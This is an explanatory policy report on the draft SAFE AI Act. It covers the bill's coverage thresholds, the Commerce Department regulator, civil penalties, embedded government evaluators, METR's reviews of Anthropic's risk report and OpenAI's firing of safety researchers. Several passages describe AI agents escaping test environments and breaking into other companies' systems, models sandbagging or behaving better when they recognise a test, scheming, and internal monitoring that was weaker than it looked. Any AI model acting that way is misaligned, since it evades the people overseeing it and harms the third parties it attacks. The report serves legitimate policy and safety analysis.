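# The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline for a federal AI safety law (the SAFE AI Act)

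## The release of 19 November 2026 and its sponsors

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, is a proposed US federal law that would set safety rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Its sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California; Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah; and Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a draft of the legal text on 2 December. The proposal was still a draft at the end of that week. An unrelated Senate bill with the same short name, S. 5057 of July 2026, would stop federal agencies from using certain AI models, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

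### Frontier models

The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the frontier developers that train them. Because a statute needs a more precise test than "most capable", drafters usually use the amount of computing that went into training. Training a model consists of arithmetic operations that repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs, so a law can set a threshold based on the number of operations.

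An earlier bill of Maloy's, the ATOMIC Act, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). (KSL gives the figure as operations per second, which measures a machine's speed, but the size of a training run is a total number of operations.) A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total. Thirty thousand such chips would take about 39 days, but few companies can pay for that many. KSL named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the companies that had probably used that much computation. Some laws add a revenue threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

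Computing power is a convenient trigger for a legal duty because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until someone tests it. But computing power is a rougher guide to danger than the model's abilities. The KSL reporter asked Andrew Caprio, a legislative assistant to Maloy, whether smaller, less known companies might be a more likely source of nuclear misuse. Caprio cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said had put millions of questions to American models and recorded the answers. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy much of a large model's ability with far less computing. The example is a reason to regulate large models, since the copied abilities came from them, but it also shows a weakness in using a computing threshold, because the copy may fall well below it.

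Events in 2026 gave lawmakers more specific reasons to look at frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change of mood to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with what Bullock calls unprecedented cyber capabilities. Bullock saw the clearest shift in the statements and actions of Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, within a few weeks around June, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, the White House issued an executive order on AI security, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of a broad federal law, the Great American AI Act.

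In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had escaped from tests and gained access to other organizations' systems, Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Members of both parties took an interest. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about a planned subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

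### What the sponsors announced

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline in a press release that linked to it, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer's office issued its own version the same day, which Targeted News Service carried. Apart from the sponsors' personal statements, the release has two short paragraphs, in which the sponsors promise mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, more transparency from frontier labs, and strong government oversight with due process. Jacobs and Maloy mention the other elements (civil penalties, an emergency power, outside review and room for stricter state law) in their comments on the bill.

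A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The leading labs began writing these voluntarily, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out that law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. A federal mandate would extend the duty nationwide. It would not by itself answer Jacobs's complaint that "the companies write their own rules", since each developer would still write its own framework. Whether the rules constrain developers depends on who checks the framework and what happens to a company that ignores it.

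Part of the checking would come through incident reports, which are required notices to the government that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its developer's control. The sponsors did not specify in the release whether "transparency" meant publication for everyone or disclosure to a regulator alone. Maloy also promised "an outside set of eyes", meaning outside evaluation, the testing or review of a model or developer by someone other than the developer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does this work by testing AI models, but it still has no basis in statute. The Great American AI Act would give it one and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

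For companies that break the rules, Jacobs named civil penalties, which are fines without a criminal prosecution. She also named a targeted emergency power to stop or restrict a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Due process matters most for the emergency power. In American law, it broadly means that the government must tell a company of a decision against it and give it a fair chance to contest that decision. An emergency order makes this harder to guarantee because the hearing may have to come after the model has gone offline.

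Under an emergency power, a developer can release a model unless an official intervenes, presumably on some evidence of danger. The official can be wrong, either by blocking a safe model or by allowing a dangerous one. Licensing instead requires the developer to wait for the government's approval, so the government can hold up a release by doing nothing.

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, or set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The Great American AI Act, by contrast, contains preemption language that DLA Piper judged could displace several state laws, including three on frontier developers. Bullock thought the act was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its preemption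 language made it worse than nothing as written.

### Outline, discussion draft and bill

An outline summarizes planned provisions without giving legislative text, so it can list "civil penalties" without settling the size of the fine, the conduct that would attract one, or the body that would impose it. A discussion draft has to address those questions, because it is legislative text that sponsors publish for comment before formally introducing a bill. The sponsors can still rewrite or drop any clause at this stage. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, Trahan said they hoped to build on it with input from workers, researchers and the public, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*.

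A bill formally exists only once a member files it in the House or the Senate. It then receives a number and goes to one or more committees. It becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides a veto. Members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, and most go no further.

In November Beyer described the outline as a blueprint meant to show the direction of the work and invite criticism. He said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees that have jurisdiction over the subject. Beyer released the draft thirteen days after the outline, on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The short gap suggests that much of the text already existed when the outline came out, and that the sponsors wanted public reaction to the general plan before people could argue over specific clauses.

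The draft is now a better guide to what the sponsors intend than their November press release, and it contains a good deal that the release left out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, described the draft. Maloy's "outside set of eyes" would include government evaluators working inside the companies. Maloy had spoken of companies showing their homework before their systems go into wide use, but under the draft the evaluators would test a model before its developer deploys it even internally, for its own staff or research.

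Models would also have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This power is broader than the emergency authority Jacobs described in November, but it is not a licensing requirement, because developers would not need approval for every release. Two other provisions had no counterpart in the press release. One would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and the other would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within stated limits.

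Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. They consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the bill became law in early 2027, most of a developer's duties would not begin until the second half of 2028.

### The sponsors and their earlier bills

The three sponsors gave different reasons for the proposal. Jacobs said that no other industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies were doing so while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, an allusion to the incidents of the summer. Beyer stressed urgency, citing those incidents and a growing number of warnings from experts. Maloy emphasized clear rules for companies, independent checking and the freedom of states to add their own safeguards, and did not mention the incidents or the penalties.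 Her case is easier to put to Republicans who dislike regulation.

Jacobs had worked with each of the other two before. On 26 March 2026 she, Beyer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Foundation models are large models, trained on vast and varied data, that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, decide what developers must disclose to it and to the public. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), developers would have to disclose a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data, how they trained the model, and whether they collect users' data during use. The bill would protect small deployers and researchers from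 this burden.

The sponsors gave different reasons in March. Beyer worried about a "black box" whose bias could lead to someone being denied a home or a loan, or to a faulty medical decision. Jacobs argued that trust would decide the global AI race, and called transparency the first step toward detecting harms and assigning responsibility for them. Lawler wanted safeguards in place before the technology outpaced them. None of the three mentioned a model escaping its developer's control. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mental Health America and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill.

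The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, which Maloy sponsored with Jacobs and KSL covered in early August, came closer to addressing that fear. It would have Energy Department laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before companies release them to the public, and it would give formal status to a government team for such work. Researchers would try to jailbreak the models, which means prompting them to bypass their safeguards, and would draw up contingency plans. The requirement would apply to developers that had exceeded the bill's computing threshold or had invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years.

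The bill also defines an "AI nuclear incident" broadly. The term covers a model that gives help with unlawfully building a weapon or that generates restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It also covers the loss of control of nuclear weapons, materials or facilities, and a foreign adversary or terrorist organization gaining access to such a system. Scheming, when a model covertly works toward ends its developers did not intend, is included if it relates to weapons or stockpiles. Two of the three sponsors had therefore already included misbehavior by the model itself in a bill, although only for nuclear hazards.

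Maloy told the reporter that people who cared about getting AI rules right and not over-regulating had approached her, and that she wanted to think ahead instead of waiting for a problem. Caprio said of the testing, "That's not putting guardrails on it", and said guardrails were a discussion for later. In November, Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, with Maloy as co-sponsor, as a bill that "puts real guardrails on frontier models".

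Of the three, Beyer has the longest institutional record on AI. Capitol Releases notes that he co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus and sat on the bipartisan House task force on AI. He was also interested in state law before the outline, and his office had announced the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act (GUARDRAILS Act) in a release that Capitol Releases reproduced.

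On 16 September 2026 Beyer and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They feared cyberattacks and risks to national security, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). The two did not produce a joint bill, and by December Trahan had a revised proposal of her own, the FRONTIER Act, which competed with Beyer's.

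On 19 November, the day the outline was released, Beyer also helped launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he co-chairs with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its members plan to push bipartisan safety bills and to bring developers, independent experts and officials together for briefings after AI security incidents. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley considered notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act.

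## Companies covered, regulator and penalties

The SAFE AI Act would apply to developers of frontier models. Neither the sponsors' November release nor the account of the draft by Hashim and colleagues gives the computing or revenue thresholds for coverage, or the size of the fines. The account is more specific about the regulator's powers. The best guides to the thresholds and fines are the numbers already in state laws and other federal bills.

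### Which developers would count

The most likely computing threshold is 10^26 operations, which Maloy and Jacobs used in their ATOMIC Act and California used in SB 53. The Great American AI Act also largely follows the state definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That bill adds a revenue test for large developers, set at $500 million according to Roll Call (2026).

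If the SAFE AI Act used the same computing threshold, it would almost certainly cover the five companies that KSL named in August. It would not cover university laboratories or the many businesses that build products on a model they rent from a larger company.

A capable model trained with less computing could fall outside the law. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests of the day. A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) used at each step by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

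Congress could close this gap by also covering any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, but small developers would then have to pay for testing too.

A revenue test would create a different gap. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, spends $1 billion of it on a training run above the threshold, and uses the resulting model only for its own research. With no customers, it would have no revenue, so a $500 million revenue test would exempt it. The sponsors seem to want such companies covered, because the SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment. The ATOMIC Act's alternative test, $2 billion invested in AI over five years, might cover this start-up.

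Later changes to a model are harder to cover in a definition. Developers now do much of their training after the first run, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted according to its scores. SB 53 counts the computing used in this later training toward its threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by training in stages.

Deciding which computing to count is harder when someone other than the original developer changes a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^23 to remove its safeguards. If the law counts the original training, the firm becomes a frontier developer after adding only 1/2,000 as much computing. If the law counts only the firm's own computing, the firm has no duties,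 and the original developer may not know that the altered model exists. Hashim and colleagues mention no special rule for open-weight models or for modifications by outsiders.

### The regulator and CAISI

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act and its two main rivals would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time, could block a model's release, and CAISI could set conditions on how companies develop their models. It is unclear from Hashim and colleagues' account whether CAISI would become the new regulator or work alongside it.

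CAISI's own position is weaker still. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it within the department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. He did so in 2025 by renaming and redirecting the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. A later secretary could do the same to CAISI, or close it. A statute would prevent that but would not protect the office's budget or keep political pressure off its director.

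Federal review of new frontier models is also voluntary for now, under the executive order that President Trump signed shortly before the Great American AI Act came out. Developers can in principle decline it. The SAFE AI Act would require this review, which would make CAISI's capacity far more important.

CAISI's capacity is small. Its appropriation was $15 million as of June 2026, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the Great American AI Act. That bill would raise the appropriation to $100 million a year and give CAISI special hiring powers, which matter because AI companies pay engineers far more than the civil service does.

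By a rough estimate, the SAFE AI Act would strain the present budget. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, $15 million pays for 50 evaluators, or ten for each of five companies, with nothing left for computing, secure facilities or staff in Washington. At the same cost, $100 million would pay for about 330. Hashim and colleagues give no budget for the SAFE AI Act, and even if the bill authorized a generous sum, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

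The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about another proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under that plan CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

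The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary block a release, but it doesn't settle what happens when the evaluators fall behind. An understaffed CAISI will let models through untested if developers may go ahead after a fixed period, and will hold up safe models along with dangerous ones if developers must wait for the tests to finish. In the second case, the law will work much like licensing, even though no one has to approve each release. Letting CAISI extend a deadline for a stated reason would be a reasonable compromise, but only if it has enough staff to make extensions rare.

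### Rules that can change

Jacobs described the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". That means leaving some decisions to an agency. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court.

The draft's most unusual provision, as Hashim and colleagues quote it, would let CAISI tell a company to "specify" a limit on how fast its models improve, or on what goes into developing them, and then to "adhere" to it. Limits on inputs are easier to enforce because a regulator can check, for example, whether a company has used more than three times as much computing as in its last training run. A limit on improvement needs an agreed scale for measuring capabilities, and a model can improve on one test but not on another.

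The quoted words seem to let the company specify the bounds, while CAISI requires it to have them and keep to them. If so, a company could choose a limit too loose to constrain it, unless CAISI could also reject that limit. CAISI's power would be much stronger if it could set the limit itself.

CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as allowing CAISI to effectively ban fully automated AI research and development, in which AI systems design and train their successors without people directing the work. Defining "meaningful" would be hard, because an engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them is involved in the process without overseeing it.

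The computing threshold will need revision too. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations at the start of the draft's 18-month delay would take about 3.5 × 10^25 by the end, and a developer building it then would fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips would also bring more companies above the threshold, including some whose models were no longer among the most capable. A regulator might therefore have good reasons to lower or raise the threshold.

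Congress would have to clearly give the Secretary the power to revise the threshold by rule. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. An explicit clause would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge than the Secretary's broad reading of a vague definition of "frontier model".

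Writing the rules could also take longer than the eighteen months the sponsors allow. The Institute for Security and Technology points to the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report four years after it passed. Eighteen months is a long wait for the public, but a new regulator would have to work quickly to hire staff and write technical standards in that time. The sponsors could reduce the risk of delay by setting initial thresholds and duties in the statute, to apply until the regulator replaced them.

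### Civil penalties

Jacobs promised "civil penalties for violations" without naming an amount. Among other proposals, the Great American AI Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, while the comparable state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million, according to the IAPP's *A View from DC*. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act set penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

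The table applies each maximum rate to a developer that uses a new model internally for 30 days without first letting government evaluators test it, assuming this counts as one violation. Over those 30 days, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $41 million, and one with $50 billion takes in about $4.1 billion.

| Maximum rate | Fine for 30 days | Share of 30 days' revenue, $500 million developer | Share of 30 days' revenue, $50 billion developer |
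|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million in total (highest state cap) | $3 million | 7% | 0.07% |
| $1 million a day (Great American AI Act) | $30 million | 73% | 0.7% |
| $10 million a day (FRONTIER Act, July, emergency orders) | $300 million | 730% | 7% |

A flat daily fine thus takes a share of revenue a hundred times larger from the smaller company. The larger one may find it cheaper to pay than to comply. If using the model a month early were worth 5% of the larger developer's revenue for that month, it would gain about $205 million, and only fines at the $10 million rate would exceed that. The European Union's AI Act avoids this problem by capping fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

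The total fine depends as much on how the law counts violations as on the rate. If each untested model were a separate violation, three models would triple the daily fine. If the law counted every use of a model, even a modest rate could lead to a very large fine. All these figures are maximums, so a regulator or judge could impose much less.

The sponsors' release does not name the body that would impose the fines or describe an appeal process. Congress could let the Commerce Department fine companies directly, subject to court review, or require the government to sue in federal court. The first route is usually faster, but it is open to constitutional challenge after *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks to fine them for fraud.

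The decision in that case depended largely on the resemblance between securities fraud and the fraud claims that juries had long heard. In *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), the court had allowed an agency to fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created those duties anew. A fine for skipping a required model test looks more like the workplace case, so the Commerce Department would have a good argument for imposing it directly. A fine for lying to the regulator about a model's abilities would be closer to fraud and easier to challenge.

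Civil penalties go to the government, but the draft's separate liability provision could compensate those harmed by a model. A developer whose model broke into another company's systems might have to pay that company for the damage, in addition to a fine for any safety rule the developer had broken. For a large developer, damages could be a stronger deterrent than a daily fine that grows only with time, because they would increase with the harm.

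## Outside evaluation, and what METR's review of Anthropic shows about it

Under the SAFE AI Act, a frontier developer would write a safety framework, let government evaluators test each new model before it is used, and meet federal safety standards. Companies already do parts of this voluntarily. In 2026 the nonprofit METR, which studies what AI models can do and what risks they pose, examined Anthropic's assessment of its own models. METR's experience gives some idea of how the bill's outside checks would work and where they would fall short.

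### Safety frameworks and disclosure

Neither the sponsors' November release nor the account of the draft by Hashim and colleagues lists what a safety framework must contain. California's SB 53 is a likely starting point. It requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The developer must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades human oversight. It breaks the law if it publishes no framework or ignores the one it published, but not if it sets lenient thresholds.

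The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards would go further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, shows why this might matter. It describes changes to Anthropic's own framework since the previous edition, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But a company whose models are getting close to a limit also has a commercial reason to move it, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the change.

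SB 53 is also the best guide to what companies might have to publish. It requires a report with each new frontier model, in which large developers summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Anthropic similarly has an internal version of its risk report and a public version with redactions. Readers of the public version have to trust that the missing passages would not change their overall impression, but in this case METR found that some of them would. Evaluators who could read both versions could tell the public whether the published one was a fair account, even if the details had to stay secret.

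### Testing before deployment

The draft's requirement to test models before internal deployment matters because a developer's staff often start using a model months before customers do. Staff may give it access to the company's code and computers and use it to help build the next model.

Anthropic's own analysis supports starting this early. In its risk report, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. The company already reviews its models before deploying them internally. A federal law that applied only from public release would miss the period Anthropic considers more dangerous.

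Even a test before internal deployment could come too late. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment, so the danger arose during testing. Evaluators who arrived after training with a list of tests could not have prevented the escape, but on-site evaluators might have, if the law let them check how well the test environment was isolated before the tests began.

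The evaluators' level of access would therefore matter as much as the timing of their evaluation. An evaluator with the same access as a customer can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, for instance by getting it to find a serious flaw in widely used software. It is much harder to show that a model is safe. The model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its assessment. The model may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

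Deeper access helps with both problems. Evaluators who can read logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company can compare its behavior there with its behavior in tests. If they can also train the model further on a dangerous task, they may bring out an ability it had concealed. Hashim and colleagues do not say what access the draft would guarantee. A right to be in the building would be of little use without rights to the logs and the model.

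After a bad result, the Secretary of Commerce could block the model's release. It is less clear what would happen if a model failed before internal deployment and the developer had no plans to release it. The government safety standards might forbid its use, with a civil penalty for ignoring them, or the Secretary might use the emergency power. Most bad results will probably call for a milder response, such as a repair and a second test, or permission to use the model only on computers with no internet connection. If blocking were the only option, officials would hesitate to use it unless the danger was obvious.

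### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October review covered the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its argument rests on eight claims, mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and one identified only as Model 2.

Anthropic first claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning broadly the skill to do harm without being noticed. It expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about. It also thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected its behavior everywhere. The evidence for this came partly from experience with earlier models and partly from experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong.

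The remaining claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring of the models' work inside the company, and whether Anthropic had considered the right dangers. Anthropic was less sure of its safeguards in the worst case, and thought it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe hidden misalignment throughout. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model.

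For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering their conclusions.

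METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

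METR's agreement that the risk is low is less reassuring than it sounds, because it rests mainly on limited model capabilities. If Anthropic trained a much more capable model with the same safeguards and methods, that reason would no longer hold, and the company might not notice that the risk had risen. METR also published the review more than three months after the July date to which its conclusion applied.

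A second review followed on 5 November, covering Anthropic's section on automated research and development, the use of AI to do AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR again concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic, which had written and recently revised that threshold, had judged that they had not crossed it. Neither review obliged the company to do anything.

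### What the law would have changed

The table compares the conditions of METR's two reviews with those that government evaluators would have under the draft.

| | October review | November review | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Internal risk report | Internal risk report and extensive non-public data | Evaluators' own tests, inside the company |
| Timing | Three months after the July date | Almost four months after the July date | Before internal or external deployment |
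| Company's control over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Not described by Hashim and colleagues |
| Power after a bad finding | None | None | Secretary can block release |

The most important change is that a company could no longer choose whether to let evaluators in. This matters because a voluntary system can cover most of the industry and still miss the developer that most needs checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside frontier companies. Of the five companies that KSL thought had probably trained models above the ATOMIC Act's threshold, only xAI was missing.

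Anthropic has since loosened its terms. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. It also said it would have no veto over their risk analyses. The October review came out five days later, but METR had agreed to it under the old terms. The new arrangement would remove many of the obstacles METR met, for as long as Anthropic keeps it.

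Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept that this is a weakness. He committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, and two months later he called for laws that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside every frontier lab (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026).

The bill could leave the public knowing less about evaluations, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' confidential business information unless the law authorizes them to. Government evaluators might learn far more than METR did in October but tell the public less. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring a public summary of each evaluation, stating how confident the evaluators are and whether any secret material was important to their conclusion. METR's reviews already include a note like this about redactions.

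The bill also would not by itself fix METR's most serious complaint, that the evidence was too weak to rule out misalignment. Suppose government evaluators reached the same conclusion about a new model as METR did, that the risk is probably low but the evidence is far from adequate for confidence. If the Secretary may block only a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, the developer could release this one. If the safety standards require the developer to show that the model is safe, the model could not be released, and perhaps no other frontier model could be either, since no company may yet be able to produce such evidence.

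The sponsors will have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A sensible middle course would be to raise the burden as models become more capable. For a model with limited capabilities, a best guess that the risk is low might be enough for release. Once a model could plausibly do great harm without being noticed, the developer would need good evidence about its alignment and safeguards.

### The OpenAI dismissals and employee protection

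Embedded evaluators can see only part of what goes on in a large company, so they need employees to tell them which logs to read, which tests went badly and where the official account is too favorable. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of whether employees can do this without risking their jobs.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job.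 OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher whose job is to brief an outside evaluator may share more than the company's policy allows, and the company may then enforce the policy strictly because it dislikes what the evaluator learned. The public evidence doesn't settle how far either happened here, but the effect on other employees is much the same either way. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An OpenAI employee who has read the news and is unsure what the policy allows has good reason to tell METR less.

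Neither the sponsors' release nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions protection for employees who raise concerns. On 16 September, about three weeks before OpenAI announced the firings, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal law (ARI, 2026). Their letter cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but leaves whistleblower protections out of the minimum and lists them among further measures that deserve attention.

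SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

Using federal employees as evaluators would therefore change the legal position of the company staff who talk to them. A safety researcher in California who reported a grave danger to a Commerce Department evaluator would be reporting to a federal authority, so SB 53 would probably apply. Evaluators would also need to hear more ordinary remarks, such as a warning that a monitoring system misses a lot or that a test was too easy. SB 53 would not clearly cover these, because employees could rarely show that any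 one of them revealed a substantial danger.

The sponsors could borrow from banking law, which makes it a crime to obstruct a federal bank examination and protects bank employees who report possible violations to a federal banking agency. A clause in the SAFE AI Act could protect any truthful answer to a government evaluator's question, even if the company's confidentiality policy forbade it. Companies would object that this exposes their most valuable secrets. A fair answer is that the evaluators would face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act for passing the secrets on. The same right would be harder to justify for conversations with private evaluators unless the law also bound them to secrecy.

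### The shortage of methods and evaluators

A more basic objection to the bill is that nobody yet knows how to do the evaluations it requires. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verifying and auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because an auditor needs a definite claim to check and an accepted way to check it. Companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those.

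The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It argued that the blueprint's duties form a sequence, although they are presented as a list, because evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act has the same problem, although its 18-month delay would leave some time to develop those methods.

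This objection is strongest against pass-or-fail certification. METR had no settled method either, yet it found that Anthropic's evidence did not support much confidence and that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Evaluators can also check many facts today, such as whether a test environment is isolated, whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system, and whether the company followed its own framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic could fix its operational failings but that the outlook is grim if the problems go well beyond those. Inspection can already do a lot about operational failings, but it cannot provide a method for aligning models when nobody has one.

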